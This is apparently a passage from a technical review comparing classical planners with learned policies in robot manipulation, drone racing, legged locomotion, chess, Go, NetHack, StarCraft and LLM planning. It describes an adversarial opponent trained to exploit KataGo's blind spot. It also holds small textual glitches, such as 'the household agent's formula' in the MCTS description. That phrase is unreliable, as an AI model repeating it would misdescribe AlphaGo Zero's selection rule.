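The newest VLAs can also transfer skills in ways that would be hard to plan for. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent model from Physical Intelligence. The company reports that the model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all of its folding demonstrations came from much smaller ones (relayed by MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). A Chinese news report, 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana against the table and swept with it. A planner could do this only if somebody had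 specified that a banana can serve as a brush. Both reports describe single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such transfer works.

VLAs can now complete long tasks too. On the simulated benchmark RoboTwin, the model in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) had a success rate of 87.8% on the shortest hard tasks and 79.2% on the longest. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a score of 86.6% for cleaning a table with a real arm and 82.5% in a less familiar setting, though these scores include credit for partly finished work and are based on ten attempts per task. These results weaken the idea that VLAs lose track of any task with many steps. They do not contradict the four-block result, because that task required the robot to find a sequence of moves it had never seen.

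None of these tests included a planner, so they don't directly measure how planners compare with learned control on cloth. A direct comparison should be possible on *RoboFolDeX*, which accepts outside entries and tests them on real robots. Each system must submit a path of gripper positions, which either a planner or a network could supply. The published comparisons are also becoming outdated. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced outside access to models newer than the π0 and π0.5 that Duggan and Shen used.

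### Using a VLA as one of the planner's skills

Shen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a VLA opens a drawer, TiPToP works out how to pack it, and the VLA closes it again. This would give the planner skills that are hard to program and give the VLA a correct order of steps.

Combining a planner with a VLA would work only if the VLA reliably carried out the planner's instructions. The planner-guided π0 completed just 59.6% of single moves, and at that rate it would have less than a 3% chance of completing seven in a row. To finish a seven-step task nine times out of ten without retries, a robot would need to succeed at each step 98.5% of the time. The planner would also need a description of each skill's preconditions and effects, either written by hand or learned from data.

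## Which works better for drones and legged robots in fast motion?

TiPToP took about seven seconds for perception and planning before moving its robot arm. A racing drone at 100 km/h would travel nearly 200 metres in that time. Fast-moving robots therefore need either a trained network or a planner that finishes within a few thousandths of a second.

### How model predictive control works

The usual planner for fast motion is model predictive control (MPC), a close relative of the optimiser in Look's best driving planner. At each instant, it measures the robot's state x₀ and chooses the next N control inputs u to

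minimise Σ cost(xₖ, uₖ), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and h(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0,

where f is a physics model and h contains the limits, such as the motors' maximum thrust or the edges of a stepping stone. The robot carries out only the first input, measures its state again and solves the problem again. If it plans one second ahead 50 times a second, it uses a fiftieth of each plan, and the constant replanning corrects small errors.

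Modern optimisation solvers are fast enough for robots in fast motion. In *Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2022), one round of optimisation for a four-legged robot took about 7 milliseconds on average, while finding the usable surfaces in the terrain map took 39 milliseconds.

A program can check every predicted step of a plan against the limits to confirm that the plan is valid under the model. Proving that a valid plan will still exist a moment later is harder. The standard method requires each plan to end in a state from which a simple backup controller can stay within the limits indefinitely, for example by hovering. The rest of the old plan followed by a moment of hovering is then a valid new plan, and the same argument applies at every later step.

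The proof requires a correct measurement of the state and a model that is either exact or has errors no larger than a known limit. Planners for legged robots usually assume much more. *DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the most troublesome assumptions: the cameras see all the ground, the feet never slip, the robot always knows which feet are on the ground, and it carries out every planned motion perfectly.

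### A controlled comparison in drone racing

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a neural network with two MPC-based controllers on the same race track. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, then uses MPC to reach each planned position at the planned time. Contouring control plans only a path and uses MPC to set the speed along it. The network learned by reinforcement learning in simulation and had no planned path. All three relied on the same simple physics model, but the network trained on many variations of it.

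| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulation with realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planners flew the fastest laps when their model was nearly right, but even then they often crashed because the simulation included a short delay and random changes in thrust and drag. With realistic aerodynamics, the network was faster and far more reliable.

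These success rates exaggerate the disadvantage of planning, because the planners were flying at the drone's limit. In earlier experiments, when researchers restricted trajectory tracking to less than the drone's full thrust, it completed every lap, in 6.12 seconds. A cautiously tuned contouring controller averaged 5.8 seconds. Laps with a dependable planner therefore took about 8% to 14% longer than the network's. For a delivery drone, the slower controller might have been the better choice, because the network still crashed in 15% of its real flights.

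Song and colleagues then built a drone that could produce thrust of twelve times its weight. The network flew it for 15 laps without crashing, reaching 108 km/h and accelerations above 12 g. Trajectory tracking crashed the same drone, and contouring control missed gates even after an expert spent a long time tuning it.

### Why a planned path can be the wrong objective

Song and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from better optimisation. They trained a network to follow the same planned flight as MPC, using the same cost formula. The network followed the plan less closely than MPC did, and both failed under realistic aerodynamics.

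They then trained two networks with the same method but different objectives, this time without varying the physics. One had to follow the planned flight, and the other had to make progress towards the next gate. Only the second passed every gate under realistic aerodynamics, so the weakness was in following a plan, regardless of the method used to follow it.

The fastest possible flight leaves almost no thrust in reserve. If a weak battery puts a drone flying at 20 m/s a tenth of a second behind schedule, it is two metres behind its planned position and cannot catch up. If that position is already round a corner, the quickest way to reduce the error is to cut the corner, perhaps hitting the frame of a gate. Contouring control allows the drone to be late but penalises it for leaving the path, even when another path would be safer.

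The successful network instead received this reward at each step:

rₖ = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01 · ‖ωₖ‖

Here g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is how fast it is rotating. The drone gains 0.2 points for moving from 10 metres away to 9.8, minus a small penalty for rotation. Crashing loses it 10 points. The drone can take any line through the gate, and the network learned to keep further from the edges than the network that followed the plan. This reward is still a stand-in for lap time. The progress between two gates adds up to the same total at any speed, so the network learns to fly fast only because the discount factor makes earlier rewards count for more.

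The result fits the earlier finding that a restriction helps only if it removes behaviours that perform better in the model than in reality. Trajectory tracking does the opposite, because it holds the drone to the flight that performs best in the model and leaves no margin for model error. A slower plan with some thrust in reserve is much less vulnerable to such error. Song and colleagues could not test MPC with the gate reward, because classical solvers cannot optimise it.

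Varying the physics in simulation also helps a network tolerate model errors. If thrust and drag change from one simulated flight to the next, a network that relies on exact values crashes often and earns little reward, so training favours flights with a margin for error. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) varied most physical parameters by 40% to 50% for most of their racing networks. On their fastest lap, the real drone kept flying even though the forces on it sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%.

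### Races against human champions

In June 2022, Song's network beat three champion pilots in time trials, but a motion-capture system gave it an almost perfect measurement of its position, which the pilots did not have. Swift, which Kaufmann and colleagues presented in 2023, also beat champions in races held in 2022. It flew with its own cameras and motion sensors, although its builders still needed motion capture to prepare it for the track.

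The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 banned such help. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates. MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three in their heats against MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final, so none of those heats compared two completed runs. MonoRace was still clearly faster, with a best time of 16.56 seconds against 19.14 for the fastest human in the knockout rounds.

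MonoRace has no path planner. A network with three layers of 64 neurons converts the drone's estimated position and motion into motor commands 500 times a second. Its perception is only partly learned. One network finds the gates in the image, and hand-written geometry and a physics model use them to estimate the drone's position. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which trains one system to turn images into motor commands, reports that no end-to-end vision system had yet combined champion-level flight with onboard computing and full transfer from simulation.

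Human pilots have also won more recent races. In *On Your Own* (2025), a human pilot recorded 5.04 seconds and the autonomous drone 5.60. At the January 2026 final in Abu Dhabi, Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's drone by five heats to four. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. According to the Malaysian news agency Bernama, the TII Racing drone's fastest lap at the event was 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832.

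These races show how good autonomous racing has become, but they are weak evidence about how much using a planner hurts performance, because none of them compared a network with a planner on the same drone. Song's experiment is still the best evidence on that question. *Race to Recovery* (2026) concludes more broadly that reinforcement learning is the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting at the limit of a vehicle's grip.

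### Why stepping stones favour a planner

A legged robot crossing stepping stones has only a few places to put each foot, while a drone can fly through a gate along many slightly different lines. A network that learns by trial and error may fall hundreds of times before it happens to hit two stones in a row, and until then it gets almost no reward to learn from. A planner can instead search its map for the stones.

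*Perceptive Locomotion through Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* shows this advantage in simulation. The planner took the four-legged robot ANYmal across an obstacle course with stepping stones, while a learned controller fell between the stones. The learned controller had not trained on stepping stones, so the result is better evidence of its difficulty with unfamiliar ground than of the limits of learning.

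A learned network can do better than MPC on rough ground without gaps. *RL + Model-based Control* (2023) tested both on random steps up to 15 cm high. MPC struggled because its simple model did not describe uneven ground well. The network coped better even though it had trained on reference motions from the same model, so it had learned to make up for some of the model's errors.

Jenelten and colleagues combined the two approaches on ANYmal. A planner chooses where each foot should land, and a network moves the joints to get it there. They compared this hybrid with two planner-based controllers and a learned one on the real robot:

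- On a floor with a gap hidden from the cameras, both planner-based controllers failed consistently in five attempts each. The hybrid crossed it in all five of its attempts, because its network had learned to ignore the map and the plan when they disagreed with what the legs felt.
- The learned controller got stuck in a visible gap only 10 cm wide. The hybrid crossed this gap ten times out of ten, and then a row of four 60 cm gaps four times out of four.

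Because the learned controller had again not trained on the hybrid's terrain, Jenelten and colleagues retrained a second learned controller on the same simulated terrain. It did as well as the hybrid where there were many places to step, but worse on stones, beams and gaps. This is the fairest of their comparisons, and in it the planner helped only where footholds were rare.

Planning footsteps also doesn't have to make a robot worse at ordinary walking. In *Integrating Model-Based Footstep Planning with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Legged Locomotion* (2024), a hybrid followed speed commands up to 2 m/s about as accurately as an end-to-end policy when both had trained only on flat ground.

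Planned footholds helped the walking robot, but a planned path hurt the drone's performance. The drone's plan prescribed its whole motion at the limit of its power. In the walking robot's hybrid controller, the network receives little more than footholds, step timing and some target joint angles, and can determine the rest of the movement.

### Moving the planner into training

More recent work on humanoid robots uses the planner only as a teacher. Dai, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Walk the PLANC*, use a simple model of walking, in which the body is a weight on top of a massless leg, to compute where and when each foot should land. During training, the network earns reward for following these motions. The finished network receives a height map of the ground and runs without the planner. In simulation, it crossed the stones far more often than an end-to-end baseline:

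| Stones | Trained without a planner | Trained with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Level, medium difficulty | 93% | 100% |
| Level, hard | 56% | 100% |
| Uneven, medium difficulty | 0% | 100% |
| Uneven, hard | 0% | 97% |

The baseline's zeros are less informative than they look because it never trained on the uneven stones. Dai and colleagues trained it only on level stones because it learned to stand still when they trained it on all the terrain at once.

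A stronger baseline removes much of the gap. In *MARCH* (2026), networks trained with and without guidance from a model travelled similar distances over stepping stones, but the guided one needed 10,000 training episodes rather than 20,000 and walked more smoothly. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (September 2026) reported 96.9% success on stepping stones for a humanoid policy with a learned world model, compared with 0% for a plain learned policy. The paper does not test a planner on the same stones, but its result suggests that sparse footholds no longer require a hand-written planner, even during training.

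### Does a planner keep its hard limits?

MPC can keep every step of its predicted path within a limit. *Combining model-predictive control and predictive reinforcement learning for stable quadrupedal robot locomotion* (Kovalev, Shkromada and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one of its main advantages. The real robot stays within the limit only if the model is accurate enough. With trajectory tracking, the planned path respected the drone's thrust limit, but the drone crashed immediately after launch. Tracking became reliable once researchers set the limit below what the motors could deliver.

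The limits can also fail to prevent a fall if the controller doesn't plan far enough ahead, because the robot may satisfy all of them until the fall is unavoidable. Kovalev and colleagues found that ordinary MPC failed with a short planning horizon, while a version combined with reinforcement learning walked stably.

In the hybrid of Jenelten and colleagues, the planned footholds are targets that the network can depart from. On flat ground, the feet landed 2.3 cm from them on average. That is accurate enough for a stone 20 cm wide, but the method doesn't guarantee that a foot will land on the stone. Being able to depart from the plan also let the robot recover from the hidden gap. A safety filter after the network could restore some hard limits, but it might also block such recoveries.

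### New goals and explanations of failure

Planners often handle new tasks without retraining. Jenelten and colleagues replaced their planner with a more detailed one that accounts for knee positions, and left the network unchanged. The tallest box the robot could reliably climb rose from about 40 cm to 48 cm. The new planner had to use the same trotting gait, and Jenelten and colleagues expect worse results if a planner uses unfamiliar step patterns.

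In drone racing, this advantage was much smaller. For a new track, trajectory tracking needs hours of computation, and contouring control needs an expert to tune it on site. Song's network for the race against the champions trained in ten minutes. A planner could still be easier to extend to a new kind of task. MonoRace flew into another team's drone in a four-drone race because it could not detect or avoid other drones. Once a camera system could detect them, engineers could add them to MPC as obstacles, whereas the network would have to train with other drones around it.

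Planners also make failures easier to explain. *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023) argues that a skilled engineer can inspect and debug a model-based controller directly, while a learned one is harder to interpret. But explaining a failure does not always lead to a fix, and it did not for the expert who tuned contouring control on the more powerful drone.

Engineers can also explain some failures of learned controllers. The network that won MonoRace's time trial crashed the drone in two of seven flights. Bahnam and colleagues compared the recorded accelerations with a physics model and found that hard turns had overloaded the motion sensor, so the drone misjudged its position. They switched to the model's predictions whenever the sensor was overloaded, and the next three flights succeeded. They could find the fault because MonoRace estimates its position in a separate step,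 which a drone can do with or without a planner.

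## How much does search add in games?

A racing drone has a few milliseconds to plan, using an inexact physics model. A chess or Go program often has several seconds per move and loses performance only when a time limit cuts its search short (S). Board games also allow an unusually clean experiment, in which researchers compare how the same trained network plays with and without search.

### How tree search uses a network

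AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) introduced, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It has one network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives each move a probability p and estimates a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. A search consists of many simulations, each with four steps:

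1. Selection: starting from the current position, keep following the move that scores highest on the household agent's formula, Q + c · p · √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move).
2. Expansion: on reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluation: run the network once on the new position to get its value v and the probabilities of its moves.
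4. Backup: return along the path, add one to each move's visit count, and update Q, the average of all the values found beyond that move.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations with c = 1 and has just found a strong continuation after move B:

| Move | p | Visits | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.2 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |

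The network rated move A highest, but the search tries move B in its next simulation. If that simulation ends in a position worth −0.5, B's average value drops only from 0.30 to 0.25. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The network also learns from the search. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the weights to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and π is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The network therefore learns to predict what a search would choose, and the next search starts from better guesses. Even without search, such a network owes much of its strength to a planner that helped to train it.

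### How Stockfish searches

Stockfish, usually the strongest chess engine, uses a different method, alpha–beta search. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, so a move is worth only as much as the position after that reply. This lets the program skip many replies. For example, after finding that move A keeps the game level, it may find that the first reply it examines to move B wins a knight for the opponent. B must then be worse than A, so the program doesn't need to examine the other replies to B.

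With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six half-moves ahead leads to 729 million final positions. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha–beta search evaluates only about 54,000 of those positions and returns the same answer. Stockfish also skips moves that merely look unpromising, which saves more time but can make it miss a good move.

A small network evaluates the positions where the search stops. Most moves change only two squares, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recomputing it, which makes each evaluation very fast. The network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish, which scored positions using human rules of thumb about chess.

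Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that uses AlphaGo Zero's method. It has a much larger network than Stockfish and searches far fewer positions per second. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. Leela has still won several online tournaments ahead of Stockfish, so both ways of combining search with a network work very well.

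### The same network with and without search

These ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. A 200-point lead corresponds to about 76%, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

In Silver's tournament, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, which played the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, so search added 2,130 points.

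Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison for Leela and for AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, with 400 simulations per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) did so for a program built on a small computing budget. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so only the differences within a row are meaningful:

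| Program | Search per move | Network alone | With search | Expected score of the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 1.8% |
| Leela (chess) | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 3.7% |
| Low-budget program (chess) | 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 0.01% |

The 2,130-point gap in the first row implies that AlphaGo Zero's network would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula assumes that odds multiply. For example, if A beats B ten times as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C a hundred times as often as it loses. A gap of this size chains more than five such steps, so a small error in each one changes the result a lot. Silver and colleagues also warn that ratings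 based only on games between related programs come out unrealistically high, so they included matches against human champions in the calculation. It is safe to conclude only that the full program would win practically every game.

AlphaGo Zero's network was still a strong player without search. The first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors, had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. Based on the rating formula, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would be expected to score 37% against it.

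The comparison gives search far more computation, because it runs the network hundreds or thousands of times per move. A fairer comparison would give the network without search the same amount of computation to use in some other way. However, part of the gain takes very little extra computation. If Leela's network evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, its rating rises from 2,292 to 2,418. This takes about 30 evaluations and amounts to a search one move deep.

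More search brings diminishing returns. Increasing the low-budget program's search from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added 137 points to its rating, which gives it an expected score of 69% against the 10,000-simulation version. A smaller network trained to imitate this program's network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, below the roughly 3,114 that the original reached with 10,000. Ten times as much search therefore did not make up for the weaker network, although developers can often trade training computation for search.

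### Chess without search

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues tested how much a neural network could learn from the search of Stockfish, a chess engine. They took ten million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken one computer about 24 years to produce. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. The network plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score.

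The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. First, humans resign lost positions that a program would play on. Second, few humans on Lichess play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Third, programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do.

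Nobody has tested such a network in slow games, where humans have time to calculate, so *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the label "grandmaster level" that many reports use. Lichess ratings also run well above those from ordinary tournaments.

Larger networks played better when they had enough training data. In a tournament between programs, networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters had ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. With only 10,000 training games, the larger networks memorised their data and did worse on new positions, but this did not happen with 100,000 games. More data improved networks of every size. In a test with smaller networks, those that learned from judgements of every move solved 83% of a set of puzzles, while those that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 66%. Most of that difference seems to come from the number of examples,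 since judging every move yields nearly 30 times as many.

Stockfish, which labelled the networks' training data, had a tournament rating of 2711 when given the same 50 milliseconds per legal move that it had for labelling. This was 412 points above the best network, which would be expected to score about 9% against it.

Ruoss and colleagues also had to add two small pieces of conventional code. One checks whether a move would repeat a position for the third time, which leads to a draw. The other helps the network finish games it is winning. When several moves all win, the network rates them nearly the same, and because it doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next, it may switch between different ways of winning without completing any. If its top five moves all have a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, Stockfish chooses among them. The network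 therefore had help from search in positions it was already winning.

### The strongest searchless networks now

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the strongest published result on the same scale. Its network has 191 million parameters and treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item. It adjusts how strongly squares influence one another to suit the position, so it can link a rook's square to the squares along its row and column. The network learned from games that Leela played against itself with search.

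| Searchless network | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, rating each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Chessformer, one evaluation | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Ruoss's network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

A better network also improves play with search. Putting Chessformer into Leela added more than 100 points at each of three time limits, and this combination won the tournaments ahead of Stockfish.

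Miłosz and colleagues then trained the one-evaluation version further by self-play without search. Its rating rose by about 17 points (±8), and they warn that picking the best of many training runs probably exaggerates even this gain. In Ruoss's tournament, Leela was rated 2858 with 400 simulations and an older network. The two rating pools differ, but the 270-million-parameter network is rated 2299 in both, so the best searchless networks are probably still several hundred points behind a network with a modest search.

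Checkmate puzzles give an idea of what is missing. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often Chessformer finds a forced mate with one evaluation per move:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network solves fewer of the longer mates partly because they give it more chances to go wrong, but each move also seems to become harder to find as the mate gets further away. To solve a mate in five, the network has to find the first move and then solve a mate in four. Dividing its solve rate for mates in five (58.0%) by its rate for mates in four (77.2%) suggests that it finds that first move about 75% of the time, compared with 99% for the first move of a mate in two. This estimate is rough because the puzzles at each length differ.

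In 71% of the puzzles that the network failed, the correct move was its second choice. This helps to explain why a little search adds so much, because the search often has to check only two or three candidates that the network has already found.

Higher puzzle accuracy does not always mean stronger play, though. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating dropped by 258 points. As with open-loop scores in driving, results on the easier test were a misleading measure of performance.

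### NetHack and StarCraft

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but a NetHack player has to explore a dungeon that is different in every game. The player must find food, fight monsters and descend more than 50 levels. A full game can take tens of thousands of actions, and a player who dies has to start over.

The 2021 NetHack Challenge was open to both hand-written and learned programs. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the hand-written programs' median score was more than four times as high as the learned programs'. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that no entry came close to winning the game.

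The winner, AutoAscend, has a list of strategies, each for one kind of behaviour, and follows the one with the highest priority (*LuckyMera*, 2023). For example, healing might come before exploring. This is closer to Aurora's written rules than to tree search, so the contest is better evidence for the value of human knowledge than for that of looking ahead.

Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's play and trained networks to imitate it. Their best network beat earlier ones by 127% when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it also practised in the game. It remained well behind AutoAscend, and making the networks larger was not enough to close the gap.

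Language models have since made progress with a different approach. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a log of everything that had happened and let it write code to search the log. The score is the estimated probability that a human who reached the same point would win the game. The best single run scored 25.7%, above the previous published best of 20.6%. With five attempts at the same dungeon, the best score rose to 40.8%. These are the best runs rather than averages, and the 2021 contest used a different score, so the results do not show whether language models have overtaken AutoAscend.

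In StarCraft II, a learned system that didn't search ahead during play reached a level that hand-written programs had never come close to. In the game, two players build bases and armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, far too many for the kind of search that works in chess. The learned system, DeepMind's AlphaStar, first imitated human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In 2019, it ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the official ladder.

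The supply of training data may be an important difference between NetHack and StarCraft. AlphaStar had a large collection of human games to imitate, and self-play always gave it an opponent of about its own strength. An agent that learns NetHack from scratch usually dies long before it reaches the later parts of the game.

Game-playing programs of the kind people used to write by hand may now become competitive again, because AI coding agents can write them. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave such agents a description of a game, a way to play it and an empty file. The agents experimented and wrote a program, which then played without any language model. GPT-6 Astra wrote three StarCraft II programs for the hardest setting, in which the built-in opponent cheats. They won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games. An earlier model, Fable 5, won none. In a small dungeon game of the same genre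 as NetHack, Astra's programs won 98% of their games.

One of the StarCraft sessions also shows why readable programs are easier to repair. A program had won with almost no time left, and the agent traced the delay to the army, which was wandering about with no record of where the enemy's buildings were. The agent added a systematic sweep of the map, and the next win took 67% less time.

These programs can do poorly outside the setting they were made for. Astra's programs for the Elite setting won at most one of six games at a harder setting. Huang and Xiao tested them only against built-in opponents, so their results can't be compared with AlphaStar's record against people.

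### When a language model writes the rules

Search needs a model of the game, which programmers normally write by hand. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write it instead. They gave Gemini the written rules and the records of five games played with random moves. It wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the next position and detects the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the program with the records, and Gemini corrected the program until it passed or Gemini ran out of attempts. For card games, Gemini also wrote code to guess the hidden cards from what a player had seen.

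Tree search then used this program to choose moves, usually with 1,000 simulations each. Its opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. Each pair played 200 games, half with each side going first:

| Game | Search won | Of these, by forfeit | Search lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
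| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 | 195 |

A player who fails to make a legal move forfeits, and neither side received a list of legal moves. The backgammon and chess results therefore mostly show that Gemini often chose illegal moves, which a simple check could have prevented. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much better evidence for search, because nearly all of those games ended normally. Lehrach and colleagues invented the generalised version, so Gemini could not have learned it from the internet.

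The search player matched or beat Gemini in four of five games with hidden information. It lost 118 games to 68 at Hand of War, a card game that Lehrach and colleagues had also invented. It forfeited 50 of those games, so it too sometimes failed to find a legal move. Gin rummy was too complicated for the method, and the program still failed many of its tests after 500 attempts. The search player still won at gin rummy because Gemini forfeited almost every game.

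Lehrach and colleagues also played their system against the same search with the correct rules. They describe the two as similarly good, but their results show their system losing 185 of 200 games of backgammon. The written program had predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly. Its rare errors may have caused many of the losses, though some other difference between the players could also be responsible.

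Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows that a rare error in the rules can weaken search. He added a rule to a small board game that gives the win to the player with more material if the game reaches its move limit. The rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of competent ones. A program without this rule passed every test on sampled games, yet search with it scored 40.4% against search with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in a fair match.

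If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, N test games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, so

expected loss = (loss from the missing rule) × (1 − r)ᴺ.

With r = 2.5%, a set of five random games misses the rule 88% of the time, and a set of 200 misses it 0.6% of the time. Language models in these experiments reliably translated written rules into code but did not work out the missing rule from examples, even when given more examples. Testing on competent play works better. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty program passed 2,000 random games, but replacing one of them with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault.

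### What a search proves

Even with perfect rules, choosing a good move is different from proving that it is good. Endgame tables contain such proofs. To build a table, a computer marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move, then works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws.

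Chess endgame tables list the result of perfect play for all positions with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in total. Each entry is correct against every possible defence, so this is verification in the strong sense. The method cannot cover the whole game, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions.

A forward search can also prove a result if it checks every reply. For example, a mate in three is certain once the program has checked every defence. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team combined endgame tables with a huge search to prove that draughts on the 8×8 board is a draw with perfect play.

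Monte Carlo tree search usually proves much less about a position than exhaustive search does. Its Q values are averages of a network's estimates over the positions the search visited. If those estimates are wrong for a whole family of positions, the averages will be wrong too until the search goes deep enough to reach the consequences.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general. The opponent let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo's network rated the ring as safe until it was almost too late to save the stones. More search made the attack less successful but did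 not stop it.

A strong human amateur learned the attack and, without a computer's help, won nearly every game against top Go programs. Based on their ratings, he should have had almost no chance. KataGo's developers later trained it against the attack, but in 2024 researchers found that newly trained opponents could still beat it.

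## Do large language models still need an external planner?

When Gemini wrote the rules of a board game as a program, a tree search still chose the moves. A language model can also plan without a search program, by reading a description of the task and writing out every action, which makes it a kind of end-to-end policy. PDDL tasks suit a comparison with symbolic planners because the same software can check plans from both.

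### The early failures

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested language models on block-stacking puzzles much like the earlier four-block example. The puzzles in their benchmark, PlanBench, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. The models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made them worse, while feedback from a reliable external checker improved them.

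Kambhampati's group therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and external checkers accept them or send them back. In March 2025, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) still stated that language models "fail to plan reliably".

### Gemini 3.1 Pro against the best classical planners

Corrêa and the same two colleagues overturned this view in November 2025 and have since added newer models to their results. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run its own search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

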